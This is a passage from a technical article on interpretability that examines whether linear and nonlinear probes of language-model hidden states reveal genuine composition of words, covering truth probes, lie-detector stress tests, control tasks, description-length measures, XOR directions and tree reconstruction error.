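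Yu and Ettinger conclude that the models represent the words of a phrase well but show little evidence of composition. The paraphrase result is weaker evidence for this than it looks. "Communication" and "telecommunications" are close in meaning, so a classifier could solve their example by comparing single words. If it fails on such pairs, about 8,800 training examples may have been too few for it to learn to compare two vectors.

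The models passed a balanced test in the same paper, but possibly for the wrong reason. "The horse ran" should be closer to "gallop" than to "dissolve", and "the color ran" should be closer to "dissolve". "Horse", "color", "gallop" and "dissolve" each appear in one correct pair and one incorrect pair, so no single word gives the answer away. But "horse" is already related to "gallop" without "ran". Yu and Ettinger note that the results resembled those of their uncontrolled tests and may depend on such word associations. The test also had only 16 comparisons.

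These results come from models that are now old and small. More recent experiments with larger models have mostly tested other properties, especially whether a statement is true.

### The truth of a statement

Marks and Tegmark (2023) built simple statements for *The Geometry of Truth*, including "The city of [city] is in [country]" and the same sentence with "is not in". In the affirmative set, every city on their list with more than 500,000 inhabitants appears in one true and one false statement.

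This alone wouldn't remove every cue. Suppose 20 of 100 cities are in China and the other 80 are spread evenly over 19 countries. If the researchers picked each false country with equal probability, China would appear in 20 true statements and about 4 false ones. A classifier could then call any statement that mentions China true and be right 83% of the time. Marks and Tegmark instead picked each false country in proportion to how often it appears in true statements. In this example, China would be in about 17 false statements, which reduces the figure to 54%. It stays above 50% because a Chinese city can't have China as its false country.

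Whether a statement is true depends on an interaction among the city, the country and "not". Let $c$ be $+1$ for Paris and $-1$ for Tokyo, let $k$ be $+1$ for France and $-1$ for Japan, and let $n$ be $-1$ if the sentence contains "not" and $+1$ otherwise. Then

$$\text{truth} = c \times k \times n$$

where $+1$ means true. "Tokyo is in Japan" gives $(-1)(-1)(+1) = +1$, and "Tokyo is not in France" gives $(-1)(+1)(-1) = +1$. If all eight statements are equally common, even two of the three values leave the truth of the statement at 50%. No sum of word scores can get more than six of the eight right. The sentence also doesn't contain the fact that Tokyo is in Japan, so the network has to supply it from what it learned in training.

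According to Marks and Tegmark, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) found that early probes Azaria and Mitchell had trained to recognise true statements failed on statements containing "not". Probes trained with a method by Burns and colleagues had similar problems. Among affirmative statements about cities, such as "Paris is in France", the true ones are also those in which the city and the country belong together. A probe trained only on these statements can score perfectly by detecting that match, without representing truth. Such a probe would classify "Paris is not in France" as true.

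### Two directions for truth

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain these failures by proposing that truth occupies two directions in the hidden state instead of one. In their account, the average hidden state for a given type of statement is

$$h = \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

Here $\tau$ is $+1$ for true statements and $-1$ for false ones, and $p$ is $+1$ for affirmative statements and $-1$ for negated ones. The vector $t_G$ is a general truth direction, and $t_P$ is a direction along which true and false statements swap sides under negation. For the city statements, $\tau p$ is $+1$ exactly when the city and country match.

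The equation predicts how a probe will generalise. A simple probe takes the difference between the average true and the average false hidden state. If its training data contain only affirmative statements, this difference points along $t_G + t_P$. Measured from the average $\mu$, its score on a negated statement is

$$\tau\,(t_G - t_P)\cdot(t_G + t_P) = \tau\,\left(\lVert t_G\rVert^2 - \lVert t_P\rVert^2\right)$$

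If $t_G$ has length 1 and $t_P$ has length 2, a true negated statement scores $1 - 4 = -3$, and the probe misclassifies every negated statement. If both have the same length, the score is 0 and the probe does no better than chance on negated statements. If the training set contains as many negated statements as affirmative ones, $t_P$ cancels out of the difference and the probe points along $t_G$.

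The same expression describes a pattern in Marks and Tegmark's plots of LLaMA-2-13B. The direction that separates true from false is $t_G + t_P$ for affirmative statements and $t_G - t_P$ for negated ones. In the plots, these two directions were opposed in early layers, as they would be if $t_P$ were longer than $t_G$. They then became perpendicular, and in later layers they pointed the same way. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the network first represents something like a close association between the city and country in a statement, and later a more abstract property that affirmative and negated statements share.

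Balanced training data also made the probes generalise better. Adding the negated city statements improved accuracy on other datasets, mostly on negated statements about the meanings of Spanish words. This could partly be because the probes had seen the word "not" in training. But adding "x is smaller than y" to "x is larger than y" helped too, and in the two larger models, probes trained only on these number comparisons were over 95% accurate on affirmative statements about Spanish words. Shared vocabulary can't explain that accuracy, because the two datasets have hardly any words in common.

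A more accurate probe didn't always find a direction that influenced the model more. Marks and Tegmark added a probe's direction to LLaMA-2-13B's hidden states for false translations and measured how far this shifted the model's output towards "true", from 0 (no effect) to 1 (as confident as for true statements). Including negated statements about cities in the probe's training data raised the effect from 0.77 to 0.85, but including "smaller than" statements lowered it from 0.71 to 0.26. They had no explanation for the drop.

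### Cues that aren't single words

Balancing the words can leave other cues, such as how probable a text is. For the affirmative city statements, truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the text. For the negated ones, the correlation was $-0.63$, because the model gives "France" a high probability after "The city of Paris is not in". Using both sets helps to separate truth from probability. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to recognise probable text. These probes classified truth well on datasets where probable statements tended to be true, but did worse than chance where they tended to be false.

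A test set that reverses the cue reveals more about a probe than one that balances it. A probe that relies entirely on the cue scores 50% on balanced data, the same as a probe that has learned nothing. On reversed data, the first probe scores 0%, which shows that it was using the cue.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) used both approaches in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, with three models that include Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 4 31B. They had the models give false answers while playing characters, for example after the instruction "You are a staunch flat-earther." The true answers came after "You are a helpful assistant." The instruction alone therefore predicted the label perfectly. To remove this cue, they also placed the true and the false answer after the same character instruction, and many of the eight published probes they tested failed, particularly in this setting.

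One reversed test asks for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, then compares the correct sum in the wrong brackets, "(13)", with an incorrect sum in the right ones, "[11]". A probe that uses instruction-following as a sign of honesty will score "[11]" higher. Each of the eight probes failed at least one of three such tests. The other two used the probability of the answer and the beliefs of the character as cues. A new probe trained on simple facts, including answers that conflicted with instructions, passed all three. Even in recent models, then, a truth probe can depend heavily on cues that its designers did not control for.

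### Misleading wording in requests for tools

Choo and colleagues recently tested the same problem with probes for what a request requires. They give each request three yes-or-no labels: whether it needs information from outside the model and the request, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it would change something in the world. "What is Cristiano Ronaldo's current club?" needs only outside information. A request to work out the tip on a restaurant bill and enter the total in an expense report needs processing and an action. The three labels give eight combinations, so random guessing gets all three right 12.5% of the time.

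The training set contains 1,600 requests, 200 for each combination. Half come mostly from existing benchmarks. The other half come from scenarios in 20 domains, such as banking and hotels. Each scenario contributes one request for every combination, so a word like "hotel" should be little help in predicting the labels in that half. The main test has 920 requests, 400 of them from five domains outside those 20. The 220 requests with misleading wording form a separate test.

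The table shows how often each method got all three labels right, in percent.

| Method | Main test | Misleading wording |
|---|---|---|
| probe on Gemma 2 9B | 94.78 | 60.91 |
| probe on Llama 3.1 8B | 94.02 | 60.45 |
| probe on Qwen 3 8B | 92.50 | 62.27 |
| probe on Mistral 7B | 92.50 | 58.18 |
| words and word pairs | 83.26 | 38.64 |
| words, word sequences and character sequences | 85.98 | 35.91 |
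| E5 sentence vectors | 84.13 | 37.27 |

On the main test, the probes score only 6.5 to 8.8 points higher than the best baseline, so wording could account for most of their success. When the wording is misleading, the probes' scores fall by 30 to 34 points and the baselines' by 45 to 50. The probes clearly use some information that the baselines lack, but they also depend considerably on wording.

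The last baseline, E5, is itself a transformer that produces a vector for a whole sentence, so its vectors can reflect how the words combine. It still did no better than word counts on the misleading requests, so context alone doesn't keep a classifier from being misled by individual words. Comparing the probes with E5 also means comparing two kinds of contextual vector. Only the other two baselines measure how well the words alone predict the label.

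The results differ greatly between the three labels. The table gives the accuracy of the Llama probe and the best baseline on the label that the wording was meant to disguise.

| Label | Llama probe, main test | Llama probe, misleading wording | Best baseline, misleading wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| needs outside information | 97.28 | 72.73 | 64.94 |
| needs processing | 97.28 | 67.14 | 55.71 |
| changes something in the world | 99.24 | 97.26 | 79.45 |

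For outside information, the probe's lead is only 6 of 77 requests, which is weak evidence. The probe does best on whether a request changes something in the world, but this label is partly lexical by definition. Choo and colleagues assign it according to the explicit verbs, so "find a hotel" doesn't count as an action even if the user means to book one, while "verify availability and book" does. Word counts can still give the wrong label, since "book" may be a noun. But identifying the verb that states the request takes simpler composition than working out whether the request already contains the information it asks for.

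Choo and colleagues asked the models to classify the main test requests in words, and the models did much worse than the probes. Given four examples, they got all three labels right for 54% to 69% of requests. The probes had 1,600 training examples, so the comparison doesn't show that the models can't express what the probes found.

### Missed cues and artificial sentences

Balancing a dataset removes only the cues its designers thought of. For example, Marks and Tegmark's compound statements have the form "It is the case both that [statement 1] and that [statement 2]". Each part is true with probability $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 71%, so half of the compounds are true. If one part is false, the compound is false, and if that part is true, the compound is true 71% of the time. A probe that represents the truth of only one part is therefore right in $0.5 + 0.293 = 79\%$ of cases, even though the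 labels are balanced.

Style is harder to balance than vocabulary. In the benchmark half of Choo and colleagues' training data, the requests that need only processing come from a school mathematics dataset, while those that need only outside information come largely from a dataset of questions about current facts. A probe could partly learn to tell the two datasets apart. Language models wrote many of the other requests, including the misleading ones, and Choo and colleagues say they can't rule out every stylistic shortcut. Designers can prevent more of these shortcuts by fixing more features of the sentences, but this makes the sentences less like ordinary text.

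Ettinger and colleagues defended artificial sentences in their 2016 proposal. People can understand "blue giraffes interrogate the apple" even though it describes an implausible event, so composition doesn't seem to depend on plausibility. Implausible sentences even have an advantage, because a network can't rely on memory when their phrases are unlikely to have appeared in its training data.

A poor score on such sentences is harder to interpret. The network may be unable to combine the words, or it may combine them well only in familiar sentences. The questions in the 2018 experiments covered only 14 nouns and verbs, and all the nouns referred to people so that any of them could perform any action. Mahowald and colleagues found that in real sentences, the nouns and the verb usually show who did what even without their order. A network that scores at chance on swapped roles could therefore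 still represent the roles correctly in most of the sentences it normally processes.

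## Did the network combine the words, or did the probe?

Balanced test sentences stop a probe from succeeding by detecting one telling word, but they don't stop it from combining several words itself. If a hidden state contains only the separate values $a$ ($+1$ for "good", $-1$ for "bad") and $n$ ($-1$ if "not" is present, $+1$ otherwise), a probe with two nonlinear units can still compute the sentiment:

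$$s = \max(0,\, a+n) + \max(0,\, -a-n) - 1$$

The score is $+1$ for "good" and "not bad", and $-1$ for "bad" and "not good". All four scores are correct, but the probe combined the words. Many researchers have used small neural networks of this type, called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), as probes, usually with far more than two units.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that linear probes of Othello-GPT predicted the colour of a disc poorly, while two-layer MLP probes had error rates as low as 1.7%. The MLPs may have computed the colour themselves by combining whose disc it is with whose turn it is.

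### What a linear probe can combine

A linear probe that receives $a$ and $n$ separately can't do the same, because sentiment is an exclusive or (XOR) of the two words, and a sum of their scores reaches at most 75% accuracy on the balanced phrases. If a linear probe on the hidden state clearly exceeds 75% on new examples, the network must have done some of the combining. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) argues more generally that a nonlinear probe may solve the task independently of what the hidden state already encodes. In the paper's preliminary tests, nonlinear probes were more accurate than linear ones but led to the same conclusions.

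Of the 16 ways to assign two labels to four phrases, the argument covers only XOR and its reverse. A linear probe that has $a$ and $n$ can produce the other 14. "Both words" and "at least one word" are additive labels, so a linear probe can still combine the words itself for "social security", as it can for any other additive label, however many words it involves.

A linear probe on a large hidden state also has thousands of weights, which may be enough to memorise the labels of many individual words. The two best-known checks on probes address this problem.

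### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well a probe can learn labels that have nothing to do with language. To build a control task for parts of speech, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag for each occurrence of the word. In "the dog chased the cat", for example, "the" might become an adverb, "dog" a verb, "chased" a noun and "cat" a preposition. No grammatical knowledge helps to predict that "dog" is a verb, so the probe has to recognise each word and remember its tag. The difference in accuracy is the probe's selectivity:

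$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}$$

The table gives results in percent for the first contextual layer of ELMo, with 45 possible tags.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| linear, restricted to 10 dimensions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
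| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP is only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on real tags, but it is far better at memorising. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training and was the most popular way to restrain probes, didn't reliably help with MLPs, but using fewer hidden units did. On the harder task of finding the word on which each word grammatically depends, the best MLP was still more accurate than the simplest probe (92.8% against 91.0%) after Hewitt and Liang had adjusted both for selectivity. They therefore don't rule out nonlinear probes.

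Hewitt and Liang also looked at the errors and found a case where the probe itself may have combined cues. The MLP often labelled singular names ending in "-s" as plural, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." The researchers suspect that the hidden state separately marks a word as a name and as having a plural-looking ending, and that the MLP combined the two. The linear probe made this mistake less often. But "both cues are present" is an additive label, so a linear probe could combine them too, and the two probes can differ only in degree.

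Selectivity detects whether a probe has memorised words, but a probe can combine words without memorising them. The two-unit probe at the start of this section could not memorise random labels for thousands of adjectives, so it would have high selectivity even though it does all the combining. An MLP with ten hidden units has more than enough capacity for the same computation.

High selectivity doesn't show that a feature needs several words either. *Model Internal Sleuthing* reports selectivity of 0.4 to 0.6 for inflection across models and languages, but a reader can usually identify the past tense from "walked" alone. A probe can learn what "walked" and "jumped" have in common, while a random labelling has no such pattern to learn. Selectivity was close to zero for a word's dictionary form. The paper attributes this to surface correlations, but matching each word form with its dictionary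 entry is also nearly a word-by-word lookup, like the control task.

The score on random labels also depends on the hidden state. Between ELMo's first and second contextual layers, the linear probe's accuracy on real tags fell from 97.2% to 96.6%, while its selectivity rose from 26.0 to 31.4 points. Hewitt and Liang attribute this to individual words being harder to identify in the second layer. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that if only the probe were responsible for success on random labels, it should be able to learn them from any representation. The paper's own method, which uses prompts instead of a separate classifier, reached 74.48% on random tags, even though other tests in the paper suggested that it was the least able to learn a task by itself.

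### Controls in recent studies

Researchers still use control tasks. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) follows Hewitt and Liang's method for part-of-speech tags, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents selectivity as a check on whether a representation "genuinely encodes the target property". This claim is too strong for a compositional property, because the representation may encode only the words.

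Controls are more useful when they are designed around a specific shortcut. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning leads to the right answer when it is inserted into another run. States from earlier positions in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by identifying each state's position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main experiments beat this second control, so they must use something besides position. The average margin was 0.284 AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

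### How much effort does the probe need?

A probe's accuracy doesn't show whether it found a simple rule or memorised thousands of cases. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure the difference in bits. They imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the hidden states, but only the sender has the labels and must transmit them in as few bits as possible. A good probe reduces the number of bits needed for the labels, but the receiver needs the probe as well, so the bits needed to transmit it also count.

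Voita and Titov calculate the total in two ways. The variational code pays for the probe's weights directly:

$$L = \text{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta}\sum_i \log_2 p_\theta(y_i \mid h_i)$$

Here $\alpha$ is a distribution over weights that both sides agree on beforehand, and $\beta$ is the distribution after training. The first term measures how far training moved the weights, and the second is the code length of the labels given the trained probe. In the online code, the sender transmits the labels in blocks and never sends the weights. After each block, both sides retrain the same probe on everything sent so far, and the sender uses it to encode the next block.

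For example, 1,000 labels with two equally likely values could be sent in blocks of 100, 400 and 500. The first block takes 100 bits because there is no trained probe yet. If the probe learns a rule from these 100 examples and then gives each correct label a probability of 0.9, the remaining 900 labels take 0.152 bits each, for a total of 237 bits. A probe that memorises may still be at chance during the second block and reach the same probability only in the third, for a total of $100 + 400 + 76 = 576$ bits. Both probes end up equally accurate, but the one that memorises needs many more examples.

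Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's tasks, using an MLP with two hidden layers. Each cell in the table gives the result for the real tags first and the random tags second.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%) | Online code (thousands of bits) |
|---|---|---|
| word vectors | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
| first contextual layer | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
| second contextual layer | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

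On the word vectors, the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags take nearly twice as many bits to encode. Across ten probes of different sizes and types, accuracy on the word vectors was higher for the random tags in eight cases, but their code length was never shorter. The variational method also removes units that the probe doesn't need. At the first contextual layer, it kept 55 and 35 units in the probe's two hidden layers for real tags, and 272 and 260 for random ones. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) still uses the method.

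A short code means that the probe needed only a simple rule, but that rule could be the one that combines the two words. The two-unit sentiment probe has few weights and could learn them from few examples. The code would be even shorter if the network had already computed the sentiment, but no code length is short enough to show that the network combined the words.

In their other experiment, Voita and Titov replaced ELMo's weights above the word vectors with random matrices, so that the layers mixed neighbouring words without having learned how. On a larger part-of-speech dataset, the variational code took 483,000 bits with the word vectors, 273,000 with the random network's first layer and 209,000 with the trained network's. Random mixing alone therefore achieved 77% of the trained network's saving. For labelling phrases as noun phrases, verb phrases and so on, it achieved 53%. Much of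 the saving comes from having any information about neighbouring words, whether or not the network has combined it usefully.

### An XOR with no evident use

A control task for composition would need a label that depends on two words together but the network has no reason to compute. Marks tried such a label in 2024, using the statements about cities from *The Geometry of Truth*. He put "Alice:" in front of half the statements and their negated versions, and "Bob:" in front of the rest. The probe had to detect whether a statement contained exactly one of the words "Alice" and "not".

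| Statement | "Alice" | "not" | Exactly one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob: The city of Calgary is in Canada. | no | no | no |
| Bob: The city of Chicago is not in the United States. | no | yes | yes |
| Alice: The city of Bangkok is in Thailand. | yes | no | yes |
| Alice: The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela. | yes | yes | no |

A language model has no obvious use for this information. Marks expected linear probes to fail, and ran the experiment to refute another researcher's suggestion that they might succeed. He took hidden states from layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B at the last token, which was always a full stop. He trained the probes on 80% of the statements and tested them on the rest. Accuracy was perfect or nearly perfect. It was also very high when the names came at the end, and for other arbitrary pairs, such as "true" or "false" followed by "banana" or "shed" after a random text.

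In a further test, Marks split the statements into those with "not" and those without, and subtracted each group's average hidden state from every hidden state in that group. For example, suppose the hidden state is $(a, n, a \times n)$, where $a$ is $+1$ for Alice and $-1$ for Bob, and $n$ is $-1$ for negated statements and $+1$ for the others. The average is $(0, -1, 0)$ for negated statements and $(0, 1, 0)$ for the others, because each group is half Alice and half Bob. Subtracting these averages sets the second coordinate to zero and leaves the third unchanged. In Marks's test, linear probes could no longer detect "not" after the subtraction, but they could still detect the XOR, so the XOR must have had its own direction.

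The XOR direction depends on training and does not arise just because a large network applies many nonlinear steps to many numbers. Marks tested this by shuffling the numbers within each of the model's weight matrices, which destroys what the model learned but preserves the overall statistics of the weights. Probes could still detect "Alice" and "not" individually, because a word starts from the same vector every time it occurs. On the XOR, however, they did no better than the 75% that a sum of two word scores can reach.

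When classifying statements as true or false, some probes on the shuffled network scored well below the 50% expected from guessing. The random split of a small balanced dataset caused this. If five of ten statements about India are true and all five land in the training set, the probe learns to associate "India" with true statements. It then mislabels the statements about India in the test set, which are all false. This can happen whenever a balanced dataset is split at random. Marks repeated the test with 10,000 other texts to check that the effect went away with more data.

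Attempts to reproduce the main result have had mixed success. Another researcher put the two names in front of Amazon reviews and probed a different model for the XOR of name and sentiment. The probes exceeded 90% accuracy on name and sentiment separately but reached at most 75% on the XOR, a result the researcher called preliminary. In Pythia-70m, a very small model, others exceeded 75% only at the last layer and at one point in training. These experiments were informal and don't settle how common such directions are.

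### Why such directions should mislead probes

If networks made every XOR readable, linear probes should generalise terribly. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for truth only on statements about geography. Let $a$ be $+1$ for true statements and $-1$ for false ones, and let $b$ be $+1$ for geography and $-1$ for other subjects. The hidden state is

$$h = (a,\; b,\; r\,ab)$$

where $r$ is the strength of the XOR direction. In the training data $b$ is always $+1$, so the third coordinate predicts truth as reliably as the first. A probe that takes the difference between the average true and false states has weights proportional to $(1, 0, r)$, and its score for a statement on another subject is

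$$a - r^2 a = (1 - r^2)\,a$$

With $r = 1$, the score is always zero and the probe is useless outside geography. The same would happen with any property that was constant in the training data, even one unrelated to truth. In practice, probes often work on new kinds of text, though rarely as well as on the kind they were trained on.

The equation also suggests an answer, because with $r = 0.5$ the score on the new statements is $0.75a$, compared with $1.25a$ in training, so every prediction is still right. Marks found some evidence that XOR directions are weak when he ordered the directions in the hidden states by how much the data varied along them. The presence of "not" appeared mainly along the first direction and the presence of "Alice" along the third, while their XOR became visible only after the fifth.

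The strength of an XOR direction seems to vary with the pair of features. A truth probe trained on statements that start with "Alice:" worked well on those that start with "Bob:", but probes trained on statements without "not" transferred less well to negated ones. Bürger and colleagues' second truth direction, along which true and false statements swap sides under negation, is also an XOR direction, combining truth with the presence of "not". A strong direction for that pair would be useful to a network because negation reverses the truth of a statement, while the speaker's name normally doesn't affect it.

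Ten features form 45 pairs but 1,013 XORs of two or more features, and the second count roughly doubles with each added feature. A network can't keep giving every XOR its own direction as the number of features grows. It may make many pairs readable but few larger combinations, though Marks's experiments didn't test combinations of three features.

### Where the directions might come from

A network doesn't need to compute an XOR deliberately for a probe to find it. If $a$ and $b$ are now 1 for a word that is present and 0 for one that is absent,

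$$a \text{ XOR } b = a + b - 2ab$$

The product $ab$ is 1 when both words are present. A linear probe can read $a$ and $b$, so it can compute the XOR if anything in the hidden state varies with the product.

Marks thought the most likely explanation, though not a very satisfying one, was that many useful features each correlate slightly with the product, and the probe adds up these weak signals. For "Michael" and "Jordan", the product is useful because it identifies a person. For "Alice" and "not", the explanation requires many features that respond more to the combination than to either word, and it isn't obvious what they would be.

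Another explanation is that the network computes each feature slightly differently when the other is present. Attention weights at a position sum to one, so an attention head that reads both "Alice" and "not" will take less from "Alice" when "not" also competes for its attention. Suppose one coordinate records "Alice" as 1 without "not" and as 0.7 with it, so that $c = a - 0.3ab$, while two other coordinates contain $a$ and $b$ exactly. Then

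$$a \text{ XOR } b = -5.67a + b + 6.67c$$

For a statement with both words, this is $-5.67 + 1 + 4.67 = 0$, and for one with only "Alice" it is $-5.67 + 6.67 = 1$. A small but consistent side effect is enough for perfect accuracy, and it would also explain why the XOR direction is weak. The large weights would also amplify any noise in the hidden state, so the side effect would have to be very regular.

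The network might also compute many combinations because they are useful. Early layers have no information about which combinations later layers will use, so training might favour producing many. Combining "not" with whatever else is in the sentence seems especially useful. This explanation is less convincing for combining "true" with "banana".

Theoretical work has since made it more plausible that networks compute many combinations at once. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) describes how a single layer can compute, for every pair of features, whether both are present, provided that few features are active at once. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained small networks to do this. One typical network had 100 inputs, three of them active at a time, and 1,000 hidden units for 4,950 pairs. Every unit had a weight of roughly 0.1 or $-0.25$ on each input,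 in no discernible pattern, rather than being reserved for particular pairs. Any two inputs therefore divide the units into four groups, according to their weights on those inputs. With a constant of 0.05 added and the other inputs ignored, the groups respond as follows.

| Active inputs | A: both weights positive | B1: only the first positive | B2: only the second positive | C: both negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
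| neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| first only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sum $4(A + C - B_1 - B_2)$ is 1 when both inputs are active and 0 otherwise. As Newgas points out, other weights on the same units produce any other function of the two inputs. For XOR, the table gives $6.67(B_1 + B_2 - 2C)$. A linear probe could therefore read the XOR of any two inputs, although nobody trained the network to compute XORs.

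The table also shows one reason probes might still generalise. Reading the first input alone takes $4(A - B_2) + 2.67(B_1 - C)$, in which no weight is larger than 4, while reading the XOR takes a weight of $-13.3$ on C. Probe training usually penalises large weights, which favours the single feature when it and an XOR fit the training data equally well.

Newgas trained the networks to detect pairs, which nobody does with a language model. When ten or more inputs were active at once, the networks began to use cruder solutions, some of them purely additive. The weights in the table look random, so it is unclear why shuffling LLaMA's weights destroyed the XOR. In another researcher's test, random networks made XORs readable only if the input contained many copies of each feature. This suggests a possible explanation. A trained language model may spread information about "Alice" over many related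 features, and shuffling the weights would destroy that redundancy.

### Readable is not the same as stored

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. A network stores features linearly if its hidden state is a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by the value of its feature:

$$h = \sum_i z_i\, a_i$$

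A feature is linearly readable if some probe vector $b_i$ recovers its value, so that $b_i \cdot h \approx z_i$ for every text in a given set. A feature can be stored without being linearly readable, because the other features in the sum interfere with the probe. If at most $k$ of $m$ features are active at once, a number of dimensions proportional to $k \log(m/k)$ is enough to recover them with any decoding method allowed, but linear probes need a number that grows almost as fast as $k^2$. A linear probe can therefore miss a combined feature that the network stores as a direction, even when a nonlinear method could recover it.

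The vector that reads a feature can also point in a different direction from the vector along which the network stores it. Suppose the network stores "cat" along $(1, 0)$ and "happy" along $(1, 1)$. The probe vector $(1, -1)$ reads "cat" perfectly, since its dot product is 1 with the "cat" vector and 0 with the "happy" vector, but it is at 45 degrees to the "cat" vector. Likewise, an accurate XOR probe gives a direction for reading the XOR, but the network may store nothing important along that direction. In the example with competing attention, the probe vector was $(-5.67, 1, 6.67)$, and it relied only on a slightly weaker trace of "Alice".

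Whether a feature is readable also depends on the texts used. Marks's probes had to work only on short statements about cities, which differed from each other in a few ways. In arbitrary text, a probe for the same XOR would have to cope with interference from many more features, so the probes could be nearly perfect on the city statements even if the signal were very faint.

If a linear probe beats 75% on balanced phrases such as "good" and "not bad", the network has mixed the words in a nonlinear way. It may have done so without representing sentiment, just as LLaMA-2-13B presumably has no concept of "exactly one of Alice and not". As a control task, researchers could pair "not" with a speaker's name in the same sentences, train a second probe on this arbitrary XOR, and compare the two probes. Testing on new words such as "not sublime" would make the comparison more demanding, because there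 is no reason to expect a side effect of how the network processes "good" to carry over to "sublime".

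## Can the composed part of a hidden state be separated from the word part?

Probing for sentiment, truth or an arbitrary XOR requires labels, and each probe tests only one property. Some researchers have instead tried to divide the vector into a part that comes from the separate words and a part that comes from combining them. They fit a function that predicts a phrase's vector from the vectors of its parts, then compare the prediction with the real vector.

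Researchers interpret the result in opposite ways. Some call a representation compositional when the parts predict the whole, in line with the principle of compositionality. Others use "composed meaning" for the residual, meaning whatever the parts don't predict.

### Two readings of the same 80%

Suppose a network represents "good", "bad", "not good" and "not bad" with three coordinates, $(a, n, 0.71\,an)$. As before, $a$ stands for the adjective, $n$ for the presence of "not", and their product $an$ for the sentiment. Each is $+1$ or $-1$.

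| Phrase | Hidden state | Best sum of word parts | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | (1, 1, 0.71) | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0.71) |
| bad | (−1, 1, −0.71) | (−1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, −0.71) |
| not good | (1, −1, −0.71) | (1, −1, 0) | (0, 0, −0.71) |
| not bad | (−1, −1, 0.71) | (−1, −1, 0) | (0, 0, 0.71) |

If the four phrases are equally common, the first two coordinates have a variance of 1 each and the third has a variance of 0.5. The words explain 2 of the 2.5 units of variance, or 80%. A researcher who measures the fit would call this representation mostly compositional, while one who keeps the residual would say that the composed meaning is in the other 20%, since the residual here is positive exactly when the phrase is positive.

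The percentage of variance that the words explain doesn't show whether the network has combined them. If the network stopped computing sentiment, the third coordinate would be zero and the words would explain 100% of the variance, but a linear probe could no longer label all four phrases. If the third coordinate instead took the values 0.71 and −0.71 at random, the words would still explain 80% of the variance, and the residual would be noise.

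### Tree reconstruction error

Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, turned the fit into a general measure called tree reconstruction error (TRE). The researcher supplies the structure of each input, for example that "not good" consists of "not" and "good", together with a composition function $*$, such as addition, and a measure of distance $\delta$. An optimiser then chooses one vector for each part so that the composed vectors come as close as possible to the real ones. If $f(x)$ is the network's vector for an input $x$ with structure $d$, and $\hat f$ is the composed approximation, then

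$$\hat f(\langle d_1, d_2\rangle) = \hat f(d_1) * \hat f(d_2)$$
$$\text{TRE}(x) = \delta\big(f(x), \hat f(d)\big)$$

For the four phrases, with addition and squared distance, the optimiser returns $(1, 1, 0)$ for "good", $(-1, 1, 0)$ for "bad" and $(0, -2, 0)$ for "not". The sum for "not good" is $(1, -1, 0)$, which is 0.5 away from the real vector. The error is the same for the other three phrases, so the average TRE is 0.5.

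The result depends heavily on the composition function. If "not" may reverse the signs of the last two coordinates of the word it modifies, it turns $(1, 1, 0.71)$ into $(1, -1, -0.71)$, and every phrase fits exactly. The sentiment that counted as an error under addition now counts as regular composition. But the researcher has to limit which functions are allowed, because Andreas proves that if every input has its own structure, some composition function always gives a TRE of zero, such as a table that lists the vector of every phrase.

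A low TRE can also mean that there is very little to compose. Andreas trained 100 pairs of networks to play a game in which a speaker describes two objects in a code and a listener tries to identify them. Pairs whose codes had a lower TRE had a smaller gap between performance on familiar and new objects (a correlation of 0.50), but they also tended to earn less reward overall (0.57). Many of the low-TRE codes were trivial, such as one in which the speaker always sends the same message. A network that gave every phrase the same hidden state would also have a TRE of zero.

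Andreas also compared TRE with human ratings of compositionality, from 0 to 5, for noun compounds such as "graduate student" and "gravy train". The vectors came from a system that learns one fixed vector per word or phrase, and the composition function was addition. Phrases with a higher TRE tended to have lower ratings, with a correlation of $-0.34$. "Application form" and "polo shirt" fitted best, while "lip service" and "nest egg" were among the worst. In this experiment, a large residual was therefore a sign of a stored idiom rather than a phrase that the reader composes from its words.

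### Predicting phrases from their halves

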